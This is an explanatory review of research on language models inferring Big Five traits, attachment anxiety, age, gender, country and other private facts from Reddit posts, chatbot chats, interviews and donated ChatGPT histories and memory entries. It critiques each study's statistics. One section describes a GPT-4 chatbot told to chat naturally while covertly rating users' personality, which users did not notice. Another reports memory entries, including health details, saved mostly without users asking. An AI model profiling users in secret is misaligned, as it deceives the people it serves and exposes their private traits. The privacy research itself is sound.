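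A language model such as GPT-4 removes that requirement. A researcher pastes in the text and asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. The model relies on what it learned in general training about how anxious or outgoing people talk. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting because they give the model no examples of texts paired with questionnaire scores. It takes a minute and no statistical skill, but nothing in the procedure calibrates the model's scores to the questionnaire's, so a 4 for extraversion may not mean the same on both.

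### Location, income and sex from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues prompted nine language models to infer personal facts from Reddit comments. They sampled 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments, all from forums likely to contain personal details. They first read the comments themselves and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to find. They could see which forum a comment came from and, in hard cases, search the web. They then gave the models only the comments and asked for their three best guesses for each attribute.

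GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched 85.5 per cent of the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" of, and 95.2 per cent of those labels matched one of its three guesses. It was right about sex in 97.8 per cent of cases, location in 86.2, age in 78.3 and income in 62.5.

To protect the Reddit users, the researchers published only invented comments modelled on the real ones. In one, a commuter complains of getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is particularly common. A program that deletes place names would not remove this clue. After the researchers ran the real comments through a commercial anonymising tool, GPT-4 still got about 55 per cent of locations right.

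The 85.5 per cent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers of the same comments, since nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived or what they earned. It also covers only attributes that those readers could work out. The researchers recorded 1,184 of 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people), and about three-quarters of those recorded had one of the two lowest difficulty ratings. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could find clues about as well as a careful human reader, at about a hundredth of the cost, but not that it could place 86 per cent of Reddit users in the right city.

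A single remark about a hook turn can be enough to establish where someone lives, but judging how conscientious they are takes more than one remark. Researchers therefore need to know whether a text contains enough evidence to judge a trait. They also need to check the judgment against something other than a second reader's opinion, and the studies below use the participants' own questionnaire scores for this.

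### Conversations that ask and conversations that don't

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested how much a chatbot's ability to infer personality depends on what it asks. They had 566 American adults each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. For some participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to hold a natural conversation while secretly rating the user's Big Five traits. For others, they told it to get to know the user as if they had just met. The rest talked to a chatbot whose only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

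Afterwards GPT-4 read each transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on each trait. The team repeated this three times and averaged the ratings.

| Chatbot's instruction | Average correlation with questionnaire | Lowest and highest for a single trait |
|---|---|---|
| Assess personality covertly | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 |

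With a correlation of 0.44, about 65 per cent of the people whom the model places above the median are above it. With a correlation of 0.12, the figure is 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers told half the participants to chat as they would with a new acquaintance and the other half to use the chatbot as they normally would, but the instructions made no significant difference. Participants rated the conversation containing the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat, so awkwardness would not have alerted them to the assessment.

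Each of the six combinations of instructions had only about 95 people, so the figures for single traits are rough. The helpful-assistant result may also be too low. GPT-4 is an old model now, though a newer one would still have little evidence of personality if a user only asked for a recipe. In addition, the participants had come to take part in a study, and Peters and colleagues suggest that people who turn to a chatbot out of real need might reveal more about their lives.

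For *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Matšenas, Lello and colleagues designed every question to bring out personality. Their 33 participants each had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each of five traits. One question was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Gemini could ask follow-up questions until it had enough information or the participant had sent ten messages. A second model then read each participant's 20 transcripts and scored the five traits. The participants also filled in a 50-item questionnaire.

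The correlations were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent interval for extraversion runs from about 0.3 to 0.77, and the one for agreeableness starts just above zero. The average correlation is close to the 0.44 that Peters and colleagues got from their covert assessment. Some of the agreement comes from the study's design, because asking whether someone would rather be alone or call a friend is almost a questionnaire item with a free-text answer.

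People can also reveal a good deal about their personality without being asked about it, provided they are talking about themselves. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial language models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Agreement between these scores and self-reports was at least as high as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between self-reports and other people's judgements. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports on a similar method for rating symptoms of mental illness. The models' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people such as friends, relatives and clinicians.

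Results for ordinary posts and letters are weaker. In an earlier study, Peters and Matz prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Facebook posts and obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, about the same as for Likes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each trait was present in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. None of the models was consistently reliable. The paper also describes a Czech study by Derner and colleagues, in which 155 people wrote a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. Both the writers' partners and outside raters judged the writers' personalities better than GPT-4 did. A complaint about a faulty product follows conventions that leave less room for personality to show.

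### Prompted and trained models on the same interviews

In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found very little agreement between language models' personality judgments from interviews and people's questionnaire scores. The researchers used recordings of 555 American adults from earlier studies of how people cope with stress. The interviewees included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from an injury or trauma, and first-year students. They described the previous day and then spoke for up to three minutes at a time about matters such as a frightening event or how they coped. Of the 555, 518 had usable scores on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

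They prompted three models, GPT-4.1 mini, a version of Meta's Llama and a version of DeepSeek, to score each transcript from 1 to 5. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not make them more accurate. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, 1,000 tokens of transcript (roughly 750 words) gave better results than 100, but the full transcript gave no further improvement.

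In October 2026 some of the same researchers used these interviews again in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). They prompted a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which means they continued its training on examples of the task. The examples were about 414 interviews paired with the speakers' questionnaire scores. The researchers fine-tuned the model twice and tested both versions on the remaining 104 or so interviews.

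| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompted | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

The transcripts evidently contain information about conscientiousness and agreeableness scores that the prompted models failed to use. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in a large sample of written answers. Models agreed better with self-reports the more the researchers adapted them to the task, and zero-shot models did worst.

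Even so, a correlation of 0.72 is surprisingly high, far above the pooled results for Facebook data or phone logs. It may partly reflect how the researchers assembled the sample. The five original studies recruited different groups and asked different questions, so a trained model can easily distinguish a firefighter's transcript from a student's. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, the model could score well by identifying the group and predicting its average rating.

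Another of the researchers' tests fits this explanation. They trained a simpler model on a numerical summary of each transcript. Its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 when it had only 82 interviews to learn from, but fell to 0.48 with all 414. A model should need many examples to learn a subtle link between wording and character, but it needs few to learn the difference between firefighters and students. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the correlation fell because they didn't adjust the model's settings as the sample grew. Calculating the correlations within each group would help show how much the model had learned about individuals.

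Life stories from a single population avoid the problem of mixed groups. The St. Louis Personality and Aging Network recorded adults aged 55 to 64 telling their life stories and gave them a 240-item questionnaire. The transcripts averaged about 2,500 words. Two teams with members in common have trained models on this collection. In *FACET*, Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used 1,332 of the interviews. They ran each transcript through an unmodified language model, combined the output with word counts from LIWC and an emotion dictionary, and trained further layers to predict the narrower facets of each trait and then the trait itself. On 266 people held back for testing, the correlations were 0.60 for openness, 0.43 for conscientiousness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.27 for agreeableness and 0.15 for neuroticism.

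Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, used the same collection and found almost the reverse of the earlier result, which suggested that people's life stories reveal their openness but hide their neuroticism. They fine-tuned a language model on overlapping sections of the transcripts and trained a second network to combine the results. The table shows the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that each method explained, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The first column shows the results of a standard regression on the word counts alone, which Arumugam and colleagues ran for comparison.

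| Trait | Word counts alone | Arumugam and colleagues | Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Neuroticism | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Arumugam and colleagues point to two differences that might explain the gap. Hussain and colleagues adapted the language model and averaged their results over five divisions of the data, while the later study used one. Neither team has tested these explanations. Someone else also needs to reproduce the 0.52, because it depended heavily on the network that combined the sections. When Hussain and colleagues replaced that network with another common type, the share explained for neuroticism dropped to 0.18.

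To predict high neuroticism, their network gave the most weight to passages about job loss, illness and isolation. These describe what happened to a person as much as their personality, although anxious people may well dwell on such events more. For openness, it gave the most weight to passages about photography, blogging and late career changes.

No trait is consistently easy to predict. Openness was the easiest to predict in the study by Arumugam and colleagues and the hardest in the fine-tuned results of Zhu and colleagues. In the study by Peters and colleagues, neuroticism had the highest figure of any trait, at 0.64, when the chatbot assessed people who used it as they pleased. An interviewer who asks about frightening events gives people little occasion to mention art or ideas, and a ten-item questionnaire has only two items on openness to check predictions against. Using a language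 model does not always improve predictions, since counting words worked as well for extraversion as the far more elaborate *FACET* model.

### Ranking people and placing them on the scale

A correlation shows whether a model puts people in the right order. It would still be perfect if the model scored everyone exactly one point too low. Peters and colleagues found that, across all their conditions, GPT-4's ratings were lower than the participants' own scores by about 0.4 points for openness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism, on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when the chatbot had drawn out enough information to rank people fairly well, its neuroticism scores would have made them seem much calmer than they had rated themselves.

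Matšenas and colleagues found that extraversion had the highest correlation between the chats and the questionnaire, but its average level differed significantly between the two, as did that of agreeableness. They described the other three traits as statistically equivalent, but with 33 people, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The participants rated both sets of scores about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, including for the two traits on which the methods disagreed.

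A model can also make the opposite error, matching a group's average score while failing to show how its members differ. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini score interviews with 102 people, nearly all of them men. GPT-4o mini's average conscientiousness score was within 0.16 points of the questionnaire average, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.02, so the model's scores didn't indicate who was more conscientious than whom. The researchers gave more weight to average differences than to correlations because, they argued, the differences show directly how close the predictions are. But a program that gave every person the group's average score would have an average difference of zero without providing any information about individuals.

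The level also shifts with the model, the text and the wording of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues' 2025 study of the larger set of interviews found that prompted models put nearly 300 too many people, in a sample of 518, in the high range for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Di Cursi and colleagues found that adding descriptions of a trait to the prompt made models more likely to say that the trait was present. A researcher can correct the level by adjusting the model's output to fit questionnaire scores from a sample of similar people, but this means collecting the scores that prompting had made unnecessary.

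The kind of error that matters depends on how the judgment is used. An advertiser looking for the most outgoing people only needs to rank them correctly, whereas a note that a user is highly anxious requires an accurate estimate of how anxious that user is.

### The same answer twice

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if the answer is right. In the 2025 study of 518 interviews, Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the transcripts and compared the scores using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the runs agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. But the highest correlation between the model's scores and the questionnaire was about 0.22, so the agreement between runs doesn't show that the scores were right.

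Rerunning a model on one transcript is also a narrow test of reliability. It shows that the model scores the same words consistently, but a trait should show in different words too. If someone talks about a bad week in March and a good holiday in June, a reliable measure of neuroticism should give similar scores both times. Matšenas and colleagues did not repeat their conversations at a later date, and list this as future work.

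Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. Di Cursi and colleagues note that in the study of 102 interviews, GPT-4o's scores correlated with GPT-4o mini's at 0.50 or more, although neither model agreed much with the questionnaire. The two models probably rely on similar assumptions about how a conscientious person talks, so the second model's scores add little information. Combining models can help when their errors differ. Wright and colleagues found that the average score across their seven models agreed with self-reports better than a single model's scores did.

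As with Likes, an unreliable questionnaire accounts for some of the low correlations. In the interview sample, the ten-item questionnaire's openness scale had an internal consistency (how well its items agree) of only 0.43. Unreliability can't explain why prompted models failed on conscientiousness, though, because a fine-tuned model predicted scores on the same questionnaire with a correlation of about 0.7.

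*On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) tested the model on written texts. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, the model's confidence ratings were unreliable, and asking for them made its predictions worse. In the example from Monteiro and colleagues, the 78 per cent attached to the hypothesis about working while ill is also a language model's estimate of its own confidence. Finding out whether such hypotheses are right 78 per cent of the time would require checking a large number of them against independent evidence about the users.

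## Inferring traits from real chatbot histories

People wrote many of the texts in those studies only because a researcher had asked for them. A person's ChatGPT history is mostly homework, code and recipes, with an occasional question about a partner or a rash, and they weren't trying to describe themselves when they typed it. Peters and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 when their chatbot behaved as an ordinary assistant, but they had just 15 messages from each person. OpenAI lets users download all their conversations, and several research teams have asked volunteers to share the files.

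### Personality from 62,000 chats

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, analysed 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the users lived in the United States and Britain and had taken a standard Big Five test. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to place people at one of three levels of each trait. It was more accurate than random guessing "in multiple cases", though not for every trait and kind of conversation.

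The main example is extraversion. On chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy was 44 per cent higher than the baseline. This is a relative gain, not a rise of 44 percentage points, so the actual accuracy depends on the baseline. If the three levels hold equal numbers of people, guessing is right a third of the time, and a 44 per cent gain brings accuracy to 48 per cent. If 40 per cent of people were at one level and the baseline always chose that level, the same gain would bring accuracy to 58 per cent.

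If the three groups were equal in size, 48 per cent accuracy would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.47 between the predictions and the questionnaire scores. That would be close to the 0.44 that Peters and colleagues got from a chatbot secretly assessing its users, but it is still a rough guide to any one person. Of 100 people the model labelled highly extraverted, about 53 would belong in the top third and about 15 in the bottom third. The 48 per cent figure also covers only one combination of trait and topic, extraversion in chats about relationships. Testing five traits on many kinds of conversation will produce a few high figures by chance, so this result needs repeating on new users.

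Press reports differ on which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais gives a top accuracy of 61 per cent and reports that the model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and worst on conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Both could be right if one outlet ranked the traits by accuracy and the other by gain over the baseline. For example, if most users scored in the middle on agreeableness, a model could be right about most of them by always guessing the middle, without learning anything from their chats.

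The topic of a chat affected the predictions, though not always in obvious ways. RBC-Ukraine reports that conversations about religion helped reveal conscientiousness. Longer histories also gave better predictions, according to Desmarais. The researchers consider the risk to any one person small but see major risks at scale, such as propaganda campaigns that tailor messages to personality.

### Attachment anxiety in short messages

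Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, studied attachment anxiety, a trait outside the Big Five that involves a fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance in close relationships. They compared 105 ChatGPT histories from people aged 18 to 25 with the same people's answers to a 12-item questionnaire. To exclude pasted essays and code, they kept only the 19,930 messages with fewer than 20 words, then used LIWC to count different types of words in them.

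More anxious people used more emotion words (a correlation of 0.31), more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28) and more language about the future (0.28). These links survived a statistical correction for the roughly 80 measures the researchers tried. Attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness, had no reliable link with any of the measures. Wang and colleagues note that these are associations across a group and that they did not try to predict anyone's score. Even if the correlation of 0.31 held in new people, a prediction from emotion words would put only about 60 per cent of them on the right side of the median.

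They also argue that the traces appear even when people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, but their evidence is weaker. They read 100 messages from highly anxious users and 100 from highly avoidant ones. Technical and homework help accounted for 59 of the anxious users' messages and 77 of the avoidant users'. But 13 of the anxious users' messages were self-expression, such as "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it", compared with 7 in the other group. The word counts were averages over all of a person's messages, so a few messages like that could produce much of the correlation. Counting the words in homework requests alone would show whether practical messages carry any trace of anxiety.

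### What 1.2 million messages disclose

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well a language model could infer facts such as users' age and country without the messages in which users state them. These inferences are easier to check than a personality score because people know their own age and country, while no questionnaire can measure exactly how anxious someone is. However, success at guessing a country is weak evidence that a model can judge neuroticism.

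Their volunteers came from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026 through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The donors were younger, more fluent in English and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in ChatGPT logs and memory entries, describes 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, also collected through Clickworker in the same countries and month.

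Before removing anything, Zaman and Garimella counted how often people disclosed personal information. They used Llama 3.3, a model Meta released in 2024, to sort 1,242,109 messages into twenty categories devised by Cögendez and colleagues, or into none. Llama labelled 34.5 per cent of the messages as containing personal information. A quarter of these concerned work or education, 19 per cent lifestyle and habits, and 12 per cent the user's mental state, personality or mood. Only 3 per cent concerned religion, 1.5 per cent politics and 0.1 per cent sexual orientation. Mental state, personality or mood therefore came up in about 4 per cent of all messages.

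The 34.5 per cent figure is probably too high as a measure of what users said about themselves. Llama's instructions were to assume that "whatever the user asks about is about them" unless the user clearly indicated otherwise. A nurse who asked about a patient's rash without mentioning the patient would therefore be counted as disclosing information about her own health. The model did not count a riddle beginning "I am a Bird" as a disclosure, but it classified a remark about blocking advertisements in a web browser under lifestyle and habits, which few people would consider sensitive.

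The median user made their first disclosure 14 per cent of the way through their history. That is surprisingly late if a third of all messages disclose something, so the 14 per cent figure may count only explicit statements of traits such as age or religion. Disclosures then continued at a fairly steady rate, with 52 per cent in the first half of the average history. A user who becomes careful after a few months has therefore already disclosed a good deal, but can still avoid many more disclosures.

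### Predictions from filtered histories

For the prediction test, Zaman and Garimella studied 1,057 people who had sent more than ten messages. They used Llama again to find and remove messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This excluded messages like "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" but not ones like "How do I pay my loan?" They then gave Llama the remaining messages and asked it for the user's country, gender and age bracket, with two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer.

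The researchers deliberately used one model for both steps. They argue that this gave the predictor no advantage over the filter, because the same model had already classified each remaining message as safe. But the filter checked messages one at a time, while the predictor used them together. The filter's rules also did not mention a user's currency, city or spouse. The data had already gone through a program that removes names and places, but such programs miss some of them. Neither the program nor the filter hid the language a user wrote in, and a history in Portuguese is a strong clue that the user is Brazilian.

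The researchers scored the predictions with a measure called weighted F1, which the results for gender illustrate. The counts follow from the group sizes and percentages in the paper.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered "female" | 181 | 56 |
| Model answered "male" | 165 | 623 |
| No clear answer | 14 | 18 |

The model predicted "female" 237 times and was right 181 times, so its precision for women was 0.76. There were 360 women, so its recall, the share of them it found, was 0.50. F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. Weighted F1 averages the two scores in proportion to group size. Because there were almost twice as many men as women, it was 0.76, and the model's poor performance on women is hard to see from that figure alone.

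Zaman and Garimella compared the model with two baselines. One always guessed the largest group. The other was XGBoost, a standard statistical method, which they trained on the same users' word frequencies, writing style and topics. The last two columns give the model's accuracy, meaning the share of people it classified correctly, and the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

| | Weighted F1: Llama | Weighted F1: XGBoost | Weighted F1: largest group | Accuracy: Llama | Accuracy: largest group |
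|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

The choice of measure again affects how impressive the results look. On gender, the gap between Llama and always answering "male" is 0.24 in weighted F1 but only ten percentage points in accuracy, because F1 heavily penalises a program that never identifies a user as a woman. On age, Llama barely beat XGBoost, but XGBoost had the advantage of training on similar users, while Llama had no examples from this group.

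Country is the strongest result, and language explains only part of it. If every Brazilian wrote in Portuguese, a program that answered "Brazil" for Portuguese speakers and "India" for everyone else would have a weighted F1 of about 0.49. Llama scored 0.86, so it could also tell many Indian, Nigerian and Pakistani users apart.

The researchers did not run the same predictions on unfiltered histories, so it is unclear how much the filter helped. Cögendez and colleagues hope their findings will lead to tools that remove personal details before a message reaches the company. A tool that removed only explicit statements would leave plenty of text from which a model could infer traits.

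To see how much history the model needed, Zaman and Garimella made each prediction twenty times, starting with the first 5 per cent of a person's messages and adding 5 per cent each time. The average history has about a thousand messages, so the first 5 per cent is around 50.

| Share of history | Country correct | Gender correct | Age bracket correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
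| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

For each person, they also found the earliest point from which the model's answer stayed correct. The median was 5 per cent of the history for gender and country, the smallest amount they tested, and 70 per cent for age. These medians exclude people for whom the model never reached a stable correct answer. They also include default guesses that happened to be correct. If the model answers "male" whenever it is unsure, it will be right about most men from the first message without having learned anything about them. For gender, the median was 5 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women.

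More history did not always make the model more accurate. It placed 94 per cent of Brazilians in Brazil when given a quarter of their messages, but only 81 per cent when given the whole history. This may be because some of them wrote more in English later.

A stronger model would probably do better overall. In a check on 100 predictions for each attribute, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 got 83 per cent of countries right, compared with 68 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter version. Its lead was about as large for gender and age. The researchers note that commercial models could be more accurate still but might refuse to guess.

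### Four stereotypes and the people they misdescribe

To find out what the model was relying on, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its written explanations and found four recurring assumptions:

- people who ask about programming, Linux or finance are men
- people with advanced technical skills live in the West
- people who write fluent English live in the United States
- people with contemporary interests are young

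The model identified the correct age bracket for 69 per cent of users aged 18 to 24, but only 35 per cent of those aged 35 to 44 and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. One user over 45, for example, asked about 3D modelling software, and the model put them in a younger bracket.

The model recognised 75 per cent of Nigerian users and 53 per cent of Pakistani users. It missed about 140 people from the two countries but named the United States or Britain only 113 times across all four countries, so it cannot have taken everyone it missed for Americans or Britons, as the researchers write in places. Its precision for India implies that it also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian. Many of these were presumably Pakistani, since the two countries share a good deal of language and culture.

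A model's written explanation may not describe what produced its answer. The pattern of errors fits the explanations, since the model misclassified 46 per cent of the women as men but only 8 per cent of the men as women. But unequal errors can also arise without any mistaken assumption about women. If most users who ask about Linux are men, a predictor built to maximise accuracy will answer "male" for all of them and be wrong about every woman among them. To distinguish between these two possibilities, the researchers could compare the share of users asking about Linux whom the model labels male with the share who are men.

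The model defaulted to the United States for a similar reason. The prompt did not specify that only four countries were possible, and the United States is a sensible first guess for a stranger who writes fluent English to ChatGPT, though it was a bad guess for this group. The error would matter little to OpenAI, which can usually tell a user's country from their internet connection, but it could matter to someone who obtains an anonymised set of chats and has no other information.

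Zaman and Garimella describe two harms, which affect different people. A young male programmer loses his privacy because the model guesses correctly. A female programmer's gender stays private when the model guesses it wrong, but a company that used the guess to choose her job advertisements would be treating her as someone else. The researchers measured only the guesses, not what any company does with them.

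Likes models can make the same kind of error, since they also apply a group's habits to an individual. But researchers can refit a Likes model on Nigerian or Pakistani users, while someone prompting a language model may not know which group its associations fit.

### The same people's searches and videos

Of the Indian volunteers, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They answered further questions about religion, education, income and their vote in India's 2024 general election. The researchers also asked about caste but did not have the model predict it, because they feared this could help legitimise automated caste profiling. The table gives the weighted F1 for each source, with the best in bold.

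| | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in 2024 | **0.52** | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | **0.90** |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | **0.62** |
| Religion | 0.71 | **0.83** | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Zaman and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT histories are about as revealing as search and viewing histories, and that each source is better for some attributes. The second part is less certain, because with only 212 people a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, and most of ChatGPT's gaps with the best other source are about that size. The gap on religion is larger, plausibly because people search YouTube for prayers, rituals and translations of scripture. Viewing histories were the weakest source for nearly every attribute,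 perhaps because people watch whatever comes up next or share an account with their family.

The high scores for gender and religion partly reflect who took part. Of the 212 volunteers, 174 were men, so always answering "male" would be right 82 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of Indians are Hindu. If the same share of the volunteers were Hindu, always answering "Hindu" would give a weighted F1 of 0.71, the same as the score for ChatGPT histories. In that case, the conversations would have added almost nothing to a guess based on the country alone.

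Votes and incomes were hard to predict from any source. For votes, the model chose between the ruling party, the main opposition and other parties, and its best score was only 0.52. For income, it treated searches for specialised business software as a sign of wealth and searches for government exams as a sign of a modest income. But wealthy people also search for directions and homework help for their children, and students look up expensive things they can't afford, so the model often misjudged both groups.

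The model applied stereotypes to searches as well. It tended to misclassify women who searched for motorcycles or whisky as men, and men who looked up romantic Bollywood songs as women. Eighteen of the 212 volunteers were 45 or older, and the model put none of them in the right age bracket from any of the four sources.

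## What audits found in stored memories

A donated ChatGPT history contains both the messages and the entries that ChatGPT saved about the user, so researchers can check what the assistant recorded. Dash and colleagues published the first of three audits in February 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Of the 80 people they studied, 58 were men and 27 lived in the United States. Most of the others lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The files of 65 people contained memory entries, 2,050 in all, or about 32 each.

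To find out how many of these entries users had requested, the researchers searched the message just before each one for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found such words before 84 entries, or 4 per cent. ChatGPT wrote the other 96 per cent without a request that the search could detect. The search would miss requests such as "from now on, use metric units" and wrongly count "save this as a PDF". The search terms listed in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

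GPT-4o then sorted the entries using the GDPR's definitions and found personal data in 28 per cent of them and special-category data in 7 per cent. Names appeared in 41 per cent of the entries with personal data. Health information appeared in 61 per cent of those with special-category data, or about 4 per cent of all entries. Just over half of the participants had at least one entry with special-category data, and 35 per cent had at least one about health.

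The 28 per cent figure understates how many entries are legally personal data, because under Article 4 even an entry about an account holder's taste in music would normally count. The researchers told GPT-4o to set aside general facts such as a language preference, so the figure is closer to the share of entries with identifying details. GPT-4o's labels are also imprecise. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74 per cent of the time. The margin of error is therefore wide for a category as small as 7 per cent.

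### What counts as psychological

In the audit's best-known result, 52 per cent of the entries contained psychological content. Dash and colleagues took their categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. GPT-4o checked each entry for seven kinds of mental state and could mark more than one. The last column of the table converts the paper's figures into shares of all 2,050 entries.

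| Category | Example | Share of psychological entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Has "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life" | 73% | 38% |
| Intentions | Wants to focus on improving self-regulation | 16% | 8% |
| Emotions | Has been feeling lonely at times | 14% | 7% |
| Beliefs | Relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short | 11% | 6% |
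| Knowledge | Did not know what a Gantt chart was, and learned | 7% | 4% |
| Percepts (how something seems to the person) | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down | 7% | 4% |
| Non-literal communication | Describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas | 2% | 1% |

"Psychological" therefore mostly means desires. The instructions to GPT-4o defined a desire as anything a person "wants, wishes, or prefers", or a goal, so even a preference for bullet points counts. The paper doesn't report how many desires were preferences of this sort. Between 14 and 30 per cent of all entries described a mental state other than a desire, depending on how much the categories overlapped.

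Several of the examples fit their categories loosely. Relying on ChatGPT for medical advice is a behaviour, although it may reflect a belief. The remark about bananas is in the table because GPT-4o had to mark any metaphor or idiom. The entry about self-regulation begins with "User wants", so it could equally be classed as a desire.

GPT-4o was also instructed not to infer mental states that an entry did not express. This prevented overinterpretation, but it made the result depend on how ChatGPT words its notes. Suppose a user types "make it shorter". The entry counts as psychological if ChatGPT stores "User prefers short answers" but probably not if it stores "Keep answers short", even though both record the same instruction.

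Two researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with GPT-4o in 93 per cent of cases on average. But most categories are rare, so a labeller who answered "no" every time on the six categories other than desires would have agreed with GPT-4o about 95 per cent of the time. The check gives reasonable support to the overall count but provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o found the right beliefs and emotions.

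Even so, some of these entries are intimate. The 14 per cent for emotions is about 150 entries among 65 people, and few people would tell a stranger about their loneliness or marijuana use. The headline figure of 52 per cent doesn't show how many entries are this personal and how many concern formatting.

### How much users had said themselves

An entry can describe a mental state simply because the user stated it. Dash and colleagues include a screenshot in which a user types "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves "User prefers work-life balance". This entry counts as psychological but involves no inference. To see how closely entries followed what users had said, the researchers compared each one with four increasingly large bodies of text. They measured the share of the entry's words that appeared in the text and had GPT-4o rate how well the text supported the entry, with 5 meaning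 directly stated.

| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found in it | GPT-4o's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and the user's earlier messages in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus entries already saved in the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

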